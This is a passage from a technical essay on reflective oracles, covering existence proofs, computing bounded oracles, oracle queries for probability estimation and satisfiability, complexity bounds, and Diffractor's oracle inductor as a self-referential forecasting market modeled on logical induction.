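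Let s be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player expects c(1 − s) from choosing 0 and (1 − c)s from choosing 1, a difference of c − s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary player would always choose 0, and so would the copy, which does best by matching it. Then c would be 0, which contradicts c > s. If c were less than s, both would always choose 1, so c would be 1, which contradicts c < s. So c = s in every equilibrium. The 2015 paper proves the same result by treating s = 0, s = 1 and the values in between as separate cases.

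For machine D, n = 1 and B = 2, so the game has five players: one main player, two copies and two auxiliaries. The polynomial is (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². The main player receives 1/2 for choosing 0. Its payoff for choosing 1 is 1 if the first copy chooses 0, −1 if only the first copy chooses 1, and 0 if both copies choose 1. If each copy independently chooses 1 with probability s, the expected payoff for choosing 1 is (1 − s) − s(1 − s) = (1 − s)². Setting this equal to 1/2 gives s = 1 − 1/√2, as before.

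### Infinitely many queries

An unbounded oracle must answer infinitely many queries, and a machine's output probabilities may no longer be continuous in the oracle's answer probabilities. For example, let K be a machine that repeatedly queries the oracle about (K, 1/2) until the answer is 1, then outputs 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. K outputs 1 with probability 1 if x > 0 but runs forever if x = 0, so its probability of outputting 1 jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as x exceeds 0.

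Fallenstein and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 deals with this by treating the output probabilities as unknowns too. For each machine M, the proof introduces a number eval(M), intended as the probability that M outputs 1. It does not calculate this number by following M's whole run. It treats the state of M after one step as a machine in its own right, and requires only that the values agree from one step to the next:

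- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin, eval(M) is the average of the values for the two possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M queries the oracle, the weights are the probabilities of the oracle's two answers.
- If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval(M) is that output.

Each rule is continuous and involves only a few unknowns. For K, the rules reduce to e = x + (1 − x)e, where e = eval(K). If x > 0, then e = 1. If x = 0, e can take any value, which fills the jump just as the freedom to randomise does at a threshold.

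The answer probabilities and the eval values together form an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The set of all such lists is convex and compact, and Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions provides a fixed point. Induction on the number of steps t then shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs a bit, both bounds converge to the probability that it outputs 1 as t grows, so eval(M) equals that probability. If M may run forever, eval(M) can lie anywhere between the two bounds.

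The same proof gives both parts of the theorem. Part (ii) lets us fix the oracle's answers outside any set R of queries, so we apply the reflection conditions only to queries in R. Part (i), the existence of an oracle that is reflective on all queries, is the case where R contains every query.

### The objection to the resource-limited proof

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* argues, in part of a sentence, that a bounded reflective oracle exists because a finite group of machines calling each other has an equilibrium. A reader expected the result to hold but objected that the argument did not seem rigorous and that a proper proof should probably come before any further work.

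Theorem 2.1(i) implies that a bounded reflective oracle exists, because an oracle that answers correctly about every machine that halts with probability 1 also answers correctly about those that do so within C steps. This holds however we resolve the ambiguities about machines that break the rule only sometimes or only indirectly. But this argument does not support the post's stronger claim that the oracles are "explicitly computable", because no program can compute an unbounded reflective oracle.

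Theorem 5.1 fills most of this gap, because a time and length limit on the whole chain produces the kind of set the theorem requires. If we instead follow the post's formal definition, which limits only a machine's own running time, the set need not be closed, but we can fix the oracle's answer at 0 for every query outside it. Those answers become constants in the polynomials, and the rest of the argument works as before.

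The reader's expectation was right, provided that machines must obey the bound under every possible oracle. The theorem does not cover machines that obey it or not depending on the oracle's actual answers, because the set of queries would then depend on the solution and we could not write down the game in advance.

### What it costs to compute a bounded oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues describe Theorem 5.1 as constructive, because any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will also find the oracle. But machine D's only solution is irrational, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate it. An approximate equilibrium also gives a weaker guarantee, because a main player may choose the worse option with a small probability, whereas a reflective oracle must never give the wrong answer when the output probability differs from the threshold.

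An exact method is available if every machine has a time limit. For each query, there are three possibilities:

- xᵢ = 1 and Pᵢ(x) ≥ pᵢ;
- xᵢ = 0 and Pᵢ(x) ≤ pᵢ;
- 0 < xᵢ < 1 and Pᵢ(x) = pᵢ.

This gives 3ⁿ combinations, each of which is a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. Tarski found a procedure that decides whether a given system of this kind has a real solution, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one of the combinations does. Some solution then consists of algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients), which a program can calculate to as many digits as it needs. To answer with probability exactly xᵢ, the program can generate random binary digits by flipping a fair coin and compare them with the binary digits of xᵢ until the two differ.

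This method requires an enormous amount of computation. With queries of at most 100 bits and at most 100 calls per machine, the game could have about 5 × 10³² players. To answer a single query, we need only the smallest closed set that contains it. For the liar machine, that set has one member and leads to a game with three players. But a query about a machine that can construct many other queries may require a large part of the full set.

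Any program that computes the oracle must take roughly C steps or more on some queries, where C is the oracle's time bound. If a program could estimate every answer probability in well under C steps, a machine could run it on a query about itself and output the opposite without exceeding the bound, which leads to the same contradiction as for a computable unbounded oracle. This lower bound on running time is also why the bounded oracle can be computable. A machine that computes the oracle's answer about itself runs past the time bound, so the oracle no longer has to be right about it.

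### Keeping the answers when the bound rises

Theorem 2.1(ii) lets us keep the old answers when a higher bound adds queries to a closed set. For finite sets, we can also do this directly with the polynomials by replacing the old variables with their known values and applying Kakutani's theorem to the remaining variables. Fallenstein and colleagues mention that their game can be adapted in the same way, but omit the details.

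Suppose the old set contains only the machine T, which outputs O(T, 1/2), and the higher bound adds a machine V. V queries the oracle about (T, 1/2) and outputs 1 if the answer is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1 − O(V, 1/2), like the liar. Let v be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (V, 1/2).

- If the oracle always answers 0 about T, V is an ordinary liar, and v = 1/2.
- If it always answers 1 about T, V always outputs 1, and v = 1.
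- If it answers 1 about T half the time, V outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − v)/2. This is above 1/2 unless v = 1, and exactly 1/2 if v = 1, so v = 1 is the only solution.

Each of T's three solutions extends to the larger set, so we never have to choose a different one. If we solved the larger system from scratch, we could get a correct solution with a different answer about T, which would also change V's behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* keeps old answers in the same way for unbounded oracles and compares this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

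If we keep raising the bound, the answers build up into a single oracle that is right about every machine that obeys some bound. A program can compute this oracle's answer to a query once it knows a bound that covers the query. But for some queries it searches for such a bound forever, because it cannot always tell a machine that needs an enormous bound from one that obeys no bound. Writing the bound into each query solves this problem, and the number n in the queries of *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* can serve as that bound.

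### Approximating the unbounded oracle

Leike and colleagues point out that the proof of Theorem 2.1 is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, so it gives no way to compute the unbounded oracle. They describe a program that approaches a reflective oracle in stages. At stage k, the program considers only the first k queries on a fixed list and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each machine for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the outputs seen so far. It leaves a small part of each oracle call's probability unassigned so that rounding the answers cannot make a correct oracle fail this check.

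If the answers pass, the program refines them at stage k + 1, changing each by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Suppose a machine on the list counts to a million and then outputs 1. The program may give it the answer 0 at threshold 1/2 and find no error for very many stages. Once the step limit is high enough for the machine to halt, every refinement of that answer fails, and the program goes back.

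There are finitely many options at each stage, so the program revises each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. An answer at stage k that is never revised is within 2⁻ᵏ of its final value, but the program can never determine which answers those are, so the oracle is limit-computable rather than computable. With closed sets of bounded machines, in contrast, we know each machine's complete behaviour before we choose any answers.

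Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive. The search is constructive, but the argument that it succeeds is not. They show that the search never runs out of options by rounding the answers of a reflective oracle, which exists by Theorem 2.1. The 2025 paper adapts the search to the stricter definition that Kusum uses, in which the answers about a machine at all thresholds must fit a single probability. It also allows machines with more than two possible outputs.

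We can use the search to prove that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also presents this result. If some machine could use any reflective oracle to decide whether an ordinary program halts, then running it with the limit-computable oracle O would give us a halting oracle. We could then calculate O's answer probabilities to any precision by checking whether the approximations will ever again move by more than a given amount. A machine could therefore calculate O's answer about itself and output the opposite, which is the familiar contradiction.

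The result rules out a method that works with every reflective oracle, but a particular oracle may still contain the answers to the halting problem. The 2025 paper shows that for any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, some reflective oracle makes that distribution computable. If a machine never halts on any input, the reflection conditions do not restrict the oracle's answers about it, so those answers can encode any sequence, including the one whose i-th bit records whether the i-th program halts. By the argument above, a reflective oracle that contains this sequence cannot be limit-computable. A bounded oracle's answers about machines that exceed the bound are similarly unrestricted, but we can set them all to 0 and compute the rest.

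## What a program can compute by querying the oracle

Each query returns one bit, which may be random if the threshold equals the machine's output probability. A program that chooses its thresholds well can still use a bounded reflective oracle to measure probabilities and to get the results of computations it has no time to run, without having to rely on a random answer. In what follows, the resource bound applies to the whole chain of queries.

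### Measuring a probability by binary search

A program can estimate the probability that a machine M outputs 1 by binary search. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle about M at the midpoint, 1/2. If the answer is 1, the probability is at least 1/2 and the program keeps the upper half. If the answer is 0, the probability is at most 1/2 and it keeps the lower half. It then repeats this on the remaining interval. After D queries, the interval has width 2⁻ᴰ. *Oracle Induction Proofs* uses the midpoint of this final interval as the estimate, which is off by at most half the interval's width. Ten queries estimate the probability to within 1/2048.

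The following search finds a probability of 3/8:

| Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 0 or 1 | 1/4 to 3/8, or 3/8 to 1/2 |

The last query's threshold equals the true value, 3/8, so the oracle may give either answer. Both possible intervals have 3/8 as an endpoint, so both are correct. Their midpoints, 5/16 and 7/16, are each off by 1/16, the largest error that three queries allow. If the search continues, every later threshold lies strictly inside the remaining interval, so the search never queries 3/8 again. A search can therefore receive at most one random answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses the same search with an unbounded oracle, and notes that the search always converges to the right value, even if it queries that value.

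Two programs that measure the same probability may get different estimates, and no number of queries can establish that a probability is exactly 3/8. An exact test would bring back the liar paradox. Let E be a machine that tests whether its own probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, then outputs 1 if the result is positive and the outcome of a fair coin flip otherwise. A positive result would make the probability 1, and a negative result would make it 1/2, so the test would be wrong either way.

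The search never runs M, so M may need far more time than the searching program has left, provided that M respects the oracle's bound. The search's running time comes from writing down D queries, each of which contains M's description and a threshold of up to D binary digits. *Oracle Induction Proofs* calculates that this takes on the order of D² steps if the description is no longer than about D bits.

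A program can also use the search to imitate M's random output. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves a more general form of this result. To produce a single bit, the program flips a fair coin before each query of the search. If the coin and the oracle's answer differ, the program outputs the answer and stops. Otherwise, it goes on to the next query. The coin flips are the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and the program outputs 1 if that number is below M's probability.

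If the target probability is 3/8, the program outputs 0 in the first round half the time and outputs 1 in the second round a quarter of the time. The remaining quarter splits evenly between 1 and 0, whichever way the oracle answers at the boundary. The program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. It needs two queries on average, but no fixed number is always enough. Under a time bound, it must stop after some number of rounds D, which changes the output probability by at most 2⁻ᴰ.

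### One query for satisfiability

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes it true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and all known algorithms take exponential time on the hardest formulas.

A program can decide whether a Boolean formula with n variables is satisfiable with only one query to the oracle. Let S be a machine that chooses an assignment by flipping n fair coins and outputs 1 if the assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. If k assignments make the formula true, then P(S = 1) = k/2ⁿ. The program queries the oracle on (S, 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾). The oracle returns 1 if the formula is satisfiable, because P(S = 1) is then at least 2⁻ⁿ, and returns 0 if it is not, because P(S = 1) is then 0.

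- If the formula is unsatisfiable, P(S = 1) is 0, which is below the threshold, so the oracle must answer 0.
- If it is satisfiable, P(S = 1) is at least 2⁻ⁿ, which is twice the threshold, so the oracle must answer 1.

For example, "(a or b) and not a" is true only if a is false and b is true. S finds this assignment with probability 1/4, which is above the threshold of 1/8, so the answer is 1. If we add "and not b", no assignment makes the formula true, so the answer is 0.

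In this query, P(S = 1) never equals the threshold, because it is always a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ and the threshold lies halfway between 0 and 2⁻ⁿ. Using 0 or 2⁻ⁿ itself as the threshold would not work. At 0, the oracle could answer at random about every unsatisfiable formula, and at 2⁻ⁿ, it could do so about every formula with exactly one satisfying assignment.

The threshold takes about n binary digits to write, so *Oracle Induction Proofs* gives the query time as on the order of n plus the length of the formula. To find a satisfying assignment, the program can set the first variable to false and query again. If the formula is still satisfiable, the program keeps that value. Otherwise, it sets the variable to true. It then repeats this for each remaining variable.

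Binary search on S can even count the satisfying assignments. If every threshold lies halfway between neighbouring multiples of 2⁻ⁿ, no answer is random, and n + 1 queries are enough to determine k. The market forecast in the next section uses both binary search and the satisfiability query.

### Random guessing and nondeterministic time

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* generalises this method to nondeterministic machines. Such a machine may have several permitted moves at each step, and it accepts its input if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Testing an assignment for a formula is a special case in which each move sets a variable to true or false.

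The post's Theorem 2 states that if a nondeterministic machine A can solve a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then an ordinary machine can solve it in time proportional to f(n), using an oracle with a bound also proportional to f(n). The proof replaces A with a randomised machine A′, which uses a random string to choose A's moves. The ordinary machine then queries the oracle once to check whether A′ accepts with probability above 2⁻ᶜᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾, for some constant c. The theorem requires that f(n) can be computed in time proportional to f(n), because the ordinary machine needs its value to set the threshold.

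The proof does not mention that the constant must be chosen carefully. If A′ draws exactly cf(n) bits and only one string leads to acceptance, A′ accepts with probability 2⁻ᶜᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾. This equals the query's threshold, so the oracle may wrongly answer 0. Adding a binary digit to the threshold, as in the satisfiability query, solves the problem.

### Recursive queries and bounded memory

Theorem 1 of the post states that a machine with an oracle can compute, in time proportional to f(n), anything an algorithm can compute with f(n) units of memory, provided the oracle's bound is of the same order as f(n). The machine can therefore take far less time than the algorithm, because an algorithm with little memory can run for a very long time. For example, a counter with 100 bits of memory can go through 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than 10³⁰, before it repeats one.

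The proof divides the work among many machines. The first machine simulates a few steps of the algorithm, writes the resulting memory contents into a query about a second machine, and outputs the oracle's answer. The second machine continues from those contents and queries the oracle about a third, and so on. The post compares this to a chain of people who each do some work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. Each machine spends most of its time writing the query, which takes time proportional to f(n). For the 100-bit counter, each of about 2¹⁰⁰ machines runs briefly, adding one to the count and passing it on.

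A reader commented that they understood everything in the post except this proof. Part of the difficulty is that c stands for both the number of steps each machine simulates and the constant in the time bound. The proof also omits the threshold for the queries and the reason errors cannot build up. Even a tiny chance of a wrong answer at each link would make the result of a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ links unreliable.

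The argument does work if every query has threshold 1/2. The algorithm halts on the last machine in the chain, which outputs the result, 0 or 1. Its probability of outputting 1 is therefore either 0 or 1, well away from the threshold, so the oracle's answer is certain. The machine before it outputs that answer, so its output is certain too. Repeating this step carries the result back to the first machine without error, however long the chain is.

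This reasoning works only if the algorithm always halts. If the algorithm loops, so does the chain, and each machine copies the oracle's answer about the next. The oracle could then consistently answer 1 about all of them or 0 about all of them, as with the machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers about it. We can prevent this by giving the algorithm a step counter that stops it once it must have repeated a state. The counter needs only about as many bits as the algorithm's memory.

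The theorem's wording is also too broad in two ways. It uses a single constant c for every f, but the constant in the proof depends on the algorithm, because some algorithms need more bits than others to record a unit of memory. It also allows "any function f", but f(n) has to be at least about n. Some algorithms need only about log n bits of working memory because they can reread the input, but a machine that runs for a multiple of log n steps cannot read the whole input, let alone copy it into a query. Neither restriction matters for the usual polynomial bounds.

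### Exponential time

The result about nondeterministic time follows from the result about memory, because an ordinary algorithm can try all of a nondeterministic machine's choices one after another and reuse the same memory each time. The separate proof for nondeterministic time is still useful because it needs one query instead of an enormous chain of them.

The same kind of recursion can do more if each machine makes several queries. A table can record the run of any ordinary program that takes 2ᵐ steps on a single tape. Row t shows the tape after t steps, with a mark for the program's position and internal state. The contents of each cell depend only on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours.

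Let Cell(i, t, s) be a machine that outputs 1 if cell i in row t contains the symbol s, and 0 otherwise. For row 0, it reads the input. For any later row, it queries the oracle about the three cells above, again with threshold 1/2, and applies the program's rule. The numbers i and t have about m binary digits, so Cell runs in time proportional to m plus the length of the input. The machines for row 0 are always right, so the oracle's answers about them are certain. The machines for row 1 are therefore always right too, and by induction so are the machines for every later row.

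A machine with a time bound of order m can therefore get the result of a computation with 2ᵐ steps. With a polynomial time bound, a program with the oracle can solve every problem that ordinary programs can solve in exponential time. This is closely related to a known result in complexity theory that alternating Turing machines, which generalise nondeterministic ones, can solve with polynomial memory exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential time.

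### How powerful the bounded oracle can be

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes the oracle as "still a step down from true omniscience", but does not prove an upper bound on the oracle's power, which a reader asked for. The limits that Leike and colleagues prove apply to the unbounded oracle. Kusum also works with the unbounded oracle, and shows that it is possible to build an ideal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis that oracle machines can express.

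The exact method for computing the bounded oracle gives a rough upper limit on its power. If the bound is C, the number of queries is at most exponential in C, and so is the size of the system of polynomial conditions on their answer probabilities. Known algorithms can decide whether such a system has a real solution using memory polynomial in its size, and therefore exponential in C. Suppose a machine within the bound solves a yes-or-no problem correctly whichever bounded reflective oracle it uses. We can find its answer by adding the condition that it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and checking whether the system still has a solution. With a polynomial bound, the oracle's power therefore lies between exponential time and exponential memory, which are not known to differ.

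The gap comes from circular queries. If no chain of queries returned to an earlier one, a program could find all the answers in only exponential time by starting with the machines that make no queries and working up, setting the answer to 0 whenever a probability equals its threshold. Circular queries such as the liar's have no starting point, so the program has to solve for all their answers together.

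### What this costs

These results rule out a fast implementation of the oracle. A program that computed the oracle's answers in polynomial time could use the satisfiability query to solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The table argument proves a lower bound without this assumption. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved substantially faster. A program that computes the oracle would solve them, so its worst-case running time must grow exponentially with C. The earlier lower bound was only roughly C steps.

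*Oracle Induction Proofs* counts each oracle answer as a single step, so its running times exclude the time needed to compute those answers. A forecast that takes polynomial time by that count could take exponential time or more on an ordinary computer. However, the lower bound applies to a program that must handle every query within the oracle's bound. A query with a small closed set, such as the liar's, takes little computation however high the oracle's bound is.

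## The oracle inductor: a market whose forecast refers to itself

Diffractor's market forecast, the oracle inductor, is modeled on the logical inductor, an earlier market that works without an oracle. In both, today's prices and today's trades depend on each other. The logical inductor handles this circularity by restricting how traders may respond to prices, whereas the oracle inductor lets them query the oracle about the prices directly.

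### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about uncertainty over facts that calculation alone can settle. Most people don't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although with enough time they could work it out without any new observations. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of some claims to be certain of everything that follows from them. Anyone sure of the rules of arithmetic would already have to be sure of the digit.

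Garrabrant and colleagues represent a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The market sets new prices every day, and traders may buy or sell shares at those prices. A deductive process also publishes more theorems each day, and each theorem rules out the worlds that contradict it. The aim is for the market to give theorems high prices long before their proofs appear.

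In one of the paper's examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Suppose the deductive process has already proved that 1 + 1 = 2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the holdings are worth $4 − $1 = $3, a gain of 53 cents. If it is false, they are worth $4, a gain of $1.53. The trader therefore profits in every world consistent with what has been proved so far.

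To judge a trader over time, we value its holdings each day in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$5, and from then on it grows by 50 cents a day.

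A trader can profit even if the deductive process never settles any proposition the trader bought. Suppose the trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The deductive process then proves "φ or ψ" but never proves either one. At least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. This criterion has many consequences, because a trader can profit from any pattern that a fast program can detect unless the prices already reflect it. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor eventually prices "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents.

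### Prices that depend on themselves

If a trader's response to every possible set of prices is known, a market can guard against that trader by setting prices at which the response makes no profit. However, such prices may not exist. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a proposition χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. χ pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a trader can profit at every price by buying χ below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or more.

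The paper therefore requires trades to depend continuously on prices. A strategy is a formula for the number of shares to buy. It may combine past and present prices with rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. If such a trader buys χ at a low price and sells it at a high one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. In effect, the trader sees prices with only limited precision. For a sequence of propositions like χ, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents, and eventually no efficient trader can tell whether the prices are above or below 50 cents.

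When strategies are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the prices exist. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The paper acknowledges that adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but the rule is continuous and therefore has a fixed point. Suppose a trader buys 2(0.6 − p) shares at price p, and sells when this is negative. The rule changes p to 1.2 − p, with the same limits. Repeatedly applying it from 0.5 alternates between 0.7 and 0.5, but p = 0.6 is a fixed point, where the trader buys nothing. In general, a trader may still buy at a fixed point if the price is already $1, or sell if it is already $0, but neither trade can make a profit.

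One set of prices has to work against every trader at once, so the construction combines the traders into a supertrader. In it, the k-th trader on a list, held to a budget of b dollars, has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The budget scales down any bet that could take the trader's losses beyond b. The fixed-point prices may be irrational, so the program searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the supertrader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The supertrader's total gain then stays below $1. If some trader exploited the market, its weighted contribution to the supertrader's winnings would grow without limit, while all the other traders together could lose at most $2, so the supertrader's gain would eventually exceed $1. Therefore, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

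In this construction, a trader's program has no access to the day's prices while it runs. It outputs a formula, and the market evaluates that formula at candidate prices. In Diffractor's version, the program can instead query the oracle about the day's price and then choose its bet itself.

### A forecast made of random worlds

The oracle inductor's forecast for day t is a randomised program, OI(t), rather than a list of prices. The program outputs a string of l(t) bits. Each bit is the truth value of one proposition, so the string is a world truncated to the first l(t) propositions. The price of a proposition is the probability that its bit is 1. Because every price comes from the same distribution over worlds, the price of "A and B" never exceeds the price of "A" on any day. A logical inductor guarantees this only in the limit.

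Instead of buying shares, a trader names a constraint, which is a Boolean formula such as "bit 1 or bit 3 is 1". This is a bet on the worlds that satisfy the formula. The next section explains how the market scores it. A single run of OI(t) goes as follows:

1. With probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾, output l(t) fair coin flips and stop.
2. Otherwise, flip f(t) coins and read the result as the text of a trader's program. (f(t) is also the number of steps a trader may take on day t.)
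3. Choose a budget: $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, and so on, up to a limit that is too high to matter on day t.
4. Obtain a constraint B from this trader, unless it fails one of the checks described below.
5. Output a string drawn from OI(t)'s own distribution, conditioned on B.

The fifth step makes the definition circular, since OI(t) generates its output from the distribution of its output.

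The random draw in the second and third steps gives each trader its weight. If k bits specify a program, the coin flips begin with those bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the program ignores the rest. Short programs therefore get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The resulting mixture of traders and budgets is a supertrader, as in a logical inductor. The oracle inductor's forecast consists almost entirely of the supertrader's bets, whereas a logical inductor sets prices in response to the supertrader.

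We can write this as an equation. Let P(x) be the probability that OI(t) outputs the world x, let w(B) be the probability that the fourth step produces the constraint B, and write δ for 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾ and l for l(t). Apart from small errors in estimating probabilities,

P(x) = δ · 2⁻ˡ + (1 − δ) · Σ w(B) · P(x | B),

where the sum runs over all constraints B. P appears on both sides. It also affects w(B), because traders may look at today's prices before they choose a constraint.

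The coin-flip share δ falls from 1/16 on day 1 to 1/8,192 on day 10. It gives every world a positive probability, so conditioning on a satisfiable constraint never requires dividing by zero. It also keeps the probabilities large enough to measure. *Oracle Induction Proofs* shows that this share alone makes every world's probability at least l(t) · 2ᵗ⁺⁴ times the width of the final interval in the market's binary search. On day 1, when the forecast has two bits, this factor is 64.

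### Getting a constraint from a random program

Most random programs are useless as traders. They may run forever, print nonsense or lose money every day. A subroutine called TradeToBool turns whatever the program does into a usable constraint. It runs the program for at most f(t) steps, reads the output as a Boolean formula, and removes any variables beyond the bits that the day's forecast covers. The subroutine replaces the result with a trivial constraint, one that every world satisfies, in three cases:

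- The program has not halted after f(t) steps.
- It tries to make a query that the rules forbid.
- The formula it outputs is unsatisfiable, which the market checks with one satisfiability query.

A trader may query the oracle only about prices. Each query must be about a machine that runs OI(i), for some day i no later than today, and outputs 1 if the resulting world satisfies a given formula. The machine uses fair coin flips for any bits in the formula that OI(i) does not cover, so propositions the market does not yet cover have a price of 50 cents. Traders cannot hand their own long computations to the oracle, but they can still test whether a formula is satisfiable, because the coin-flip share gives every satisfiable formula a positive price, while an unsatisfiable one has price 0.

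A program may also flip coins before it outputs a formula. A program that outputs "bit 1 is 1" on heads and "bit 2 is 0" on tails splits its bet equally between the two. Randomising lets a trader spread a bet over far more formulas than it could write down in f(t) steps.

The market checks the trader's budget before running the trader for today. A second subroutine, OverBudget, picks a random earlier day n and a random world. If the deductive process had ruled out that world by day n, OverBudget outputs 0. Otherwise it adds up the trader's results in that world through day n, and outputs 1 if the trader had lost more than b − 1 dollars. A trader can lose at most one dollar a day, so this check stops the trader while it can still cover its next loss, up to a small error.

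The market does not run OverBudget. It queries the oracle about whether OverBudget outputs 1 with probability above

2⁻ˡ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ / (2(t − 1)).

There are t − 1 earlier days and at most 2ˡ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ worlds for each. If the trader is over budget in any combination of day and world, OverBudget finds one with at least twice the threshold probability, and otherwise the probability is 0. So a single query covers every earlier day and every world, just as a single query can cover every assignment in a satisfiability test. If the answer is 1, the market replaces the trader's constraint with the trivial one. The market has to skip the check on day 1, because there are no earlier days and the formula for the threshold would divide by zero.

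OverBudget has to estimate old prices and old bets, and it rounds every estimate against the trader. Each day it repeats the estimates with a longer binary search, so a trader just inside its limit may fail the check one day and pass it later, when the estimates are more accurate. A trader that is clearly over budget is excluded permanently, because the check covers its whole past. Logical induction scales a bet down to fit the remaining budget, while the oracle inductor either accepts the bet in full or ignores it.

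A trader ignored in this way still has a share of the forecast. Its constraint is trivial, so the fifth step draws a world from OI(t)'s unconditioned distribution, and the trader's term in the equation is a multiple of P(x) itself.

### Sampling a world one bit at a time

The subroutine Approx samples under a constraint by building the world one bit at a time. It starts with the empty string and calls another subroutine, NextBit, once for each of the l(t) bits. Approx doesn't use the more obvious method of running OI(t) repeatedly until it outputs a world that satisfies the constraint, because those runs would happen inside a run of OI(t), and each would have to start repeated runs of its own.

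NextBit first asks whether the bits chosen so far, together with the constraint, still allow the next bit to be 0. If not, the next bit is 1. If they allow 0 but not 1, the next bit is 0. If they allow both, NextBit uses binary search to estimate two probabilities:

- the probability that OI(t) outputs a world that satisfies the constraint, begins with the bits chosen so far and continues with a 1;
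- the same probability without any condition on the next bit.

The program divides the first by the second and caps the ratio at 1, since estimation errors could push it slightly higher. It then outputs 1 with the resulting probability.

Suppose the forecast covers two bits and the constraint is "bit 1 or bit 2 is 1":

| World | Forecast | Forecast under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 | 0 |
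| 01 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2/9 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 4/9 |

Worlds that satisfy the constraint have a total probability of 0.9, and those that also begin with 1 have a total of 0.6. NextBit therefore makes the first bit 1 with probability 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the first bit is 0, only 01 satisfies the constraint, so the second bit must be 1. If the first bit is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities along each path gives the last column, which is the forecast conditioned on the constraint.

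On day t, each binary search takes l(t) + log₂ l(t) + 2t + 7 rounds, with the logarithm rounded up. A forecast of 100 bits on day 10 therefore needs 134 rounds per search. Sampling one world takes two searches per bit, or up to 26,800 queries, plus another 200 to check satisfiability.

### Why the definition does not go round in circles

A run of OI(t) makes four kinds of query, and only some of them concern today's forecast:

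| Purpose of the query | What the machine in the query does | Forecasts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing satisfiability | guesses a string and checks it against a formula | none |
| Checking a budget | adds up a trader's past results | days before t |
| Looking up a price for a trader | runs OI(i) and checks a formula | any day i up to and including t |
| Choosing the next bit | runs OI(t) and checks a formula | day t |

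OI(t) therefore refers to itself when it selects a bit and when a trader queries today's price. The budget check is not self-referential because it uses only earlier days, and on each of those days the trader could query prices only from that day or before.

Without an oracle, both loops would be fatal. Suppose we replaced each query about today's forecast with sample runs of OI(t). A sample run that gets past the first step needs sample runs of its own. On day 1, a run stops at the first step with probability 1/16. Even if every other run needed only two samples, the probability q that the process ever ends would satisfy

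q = 1/16 + (15/16)q².

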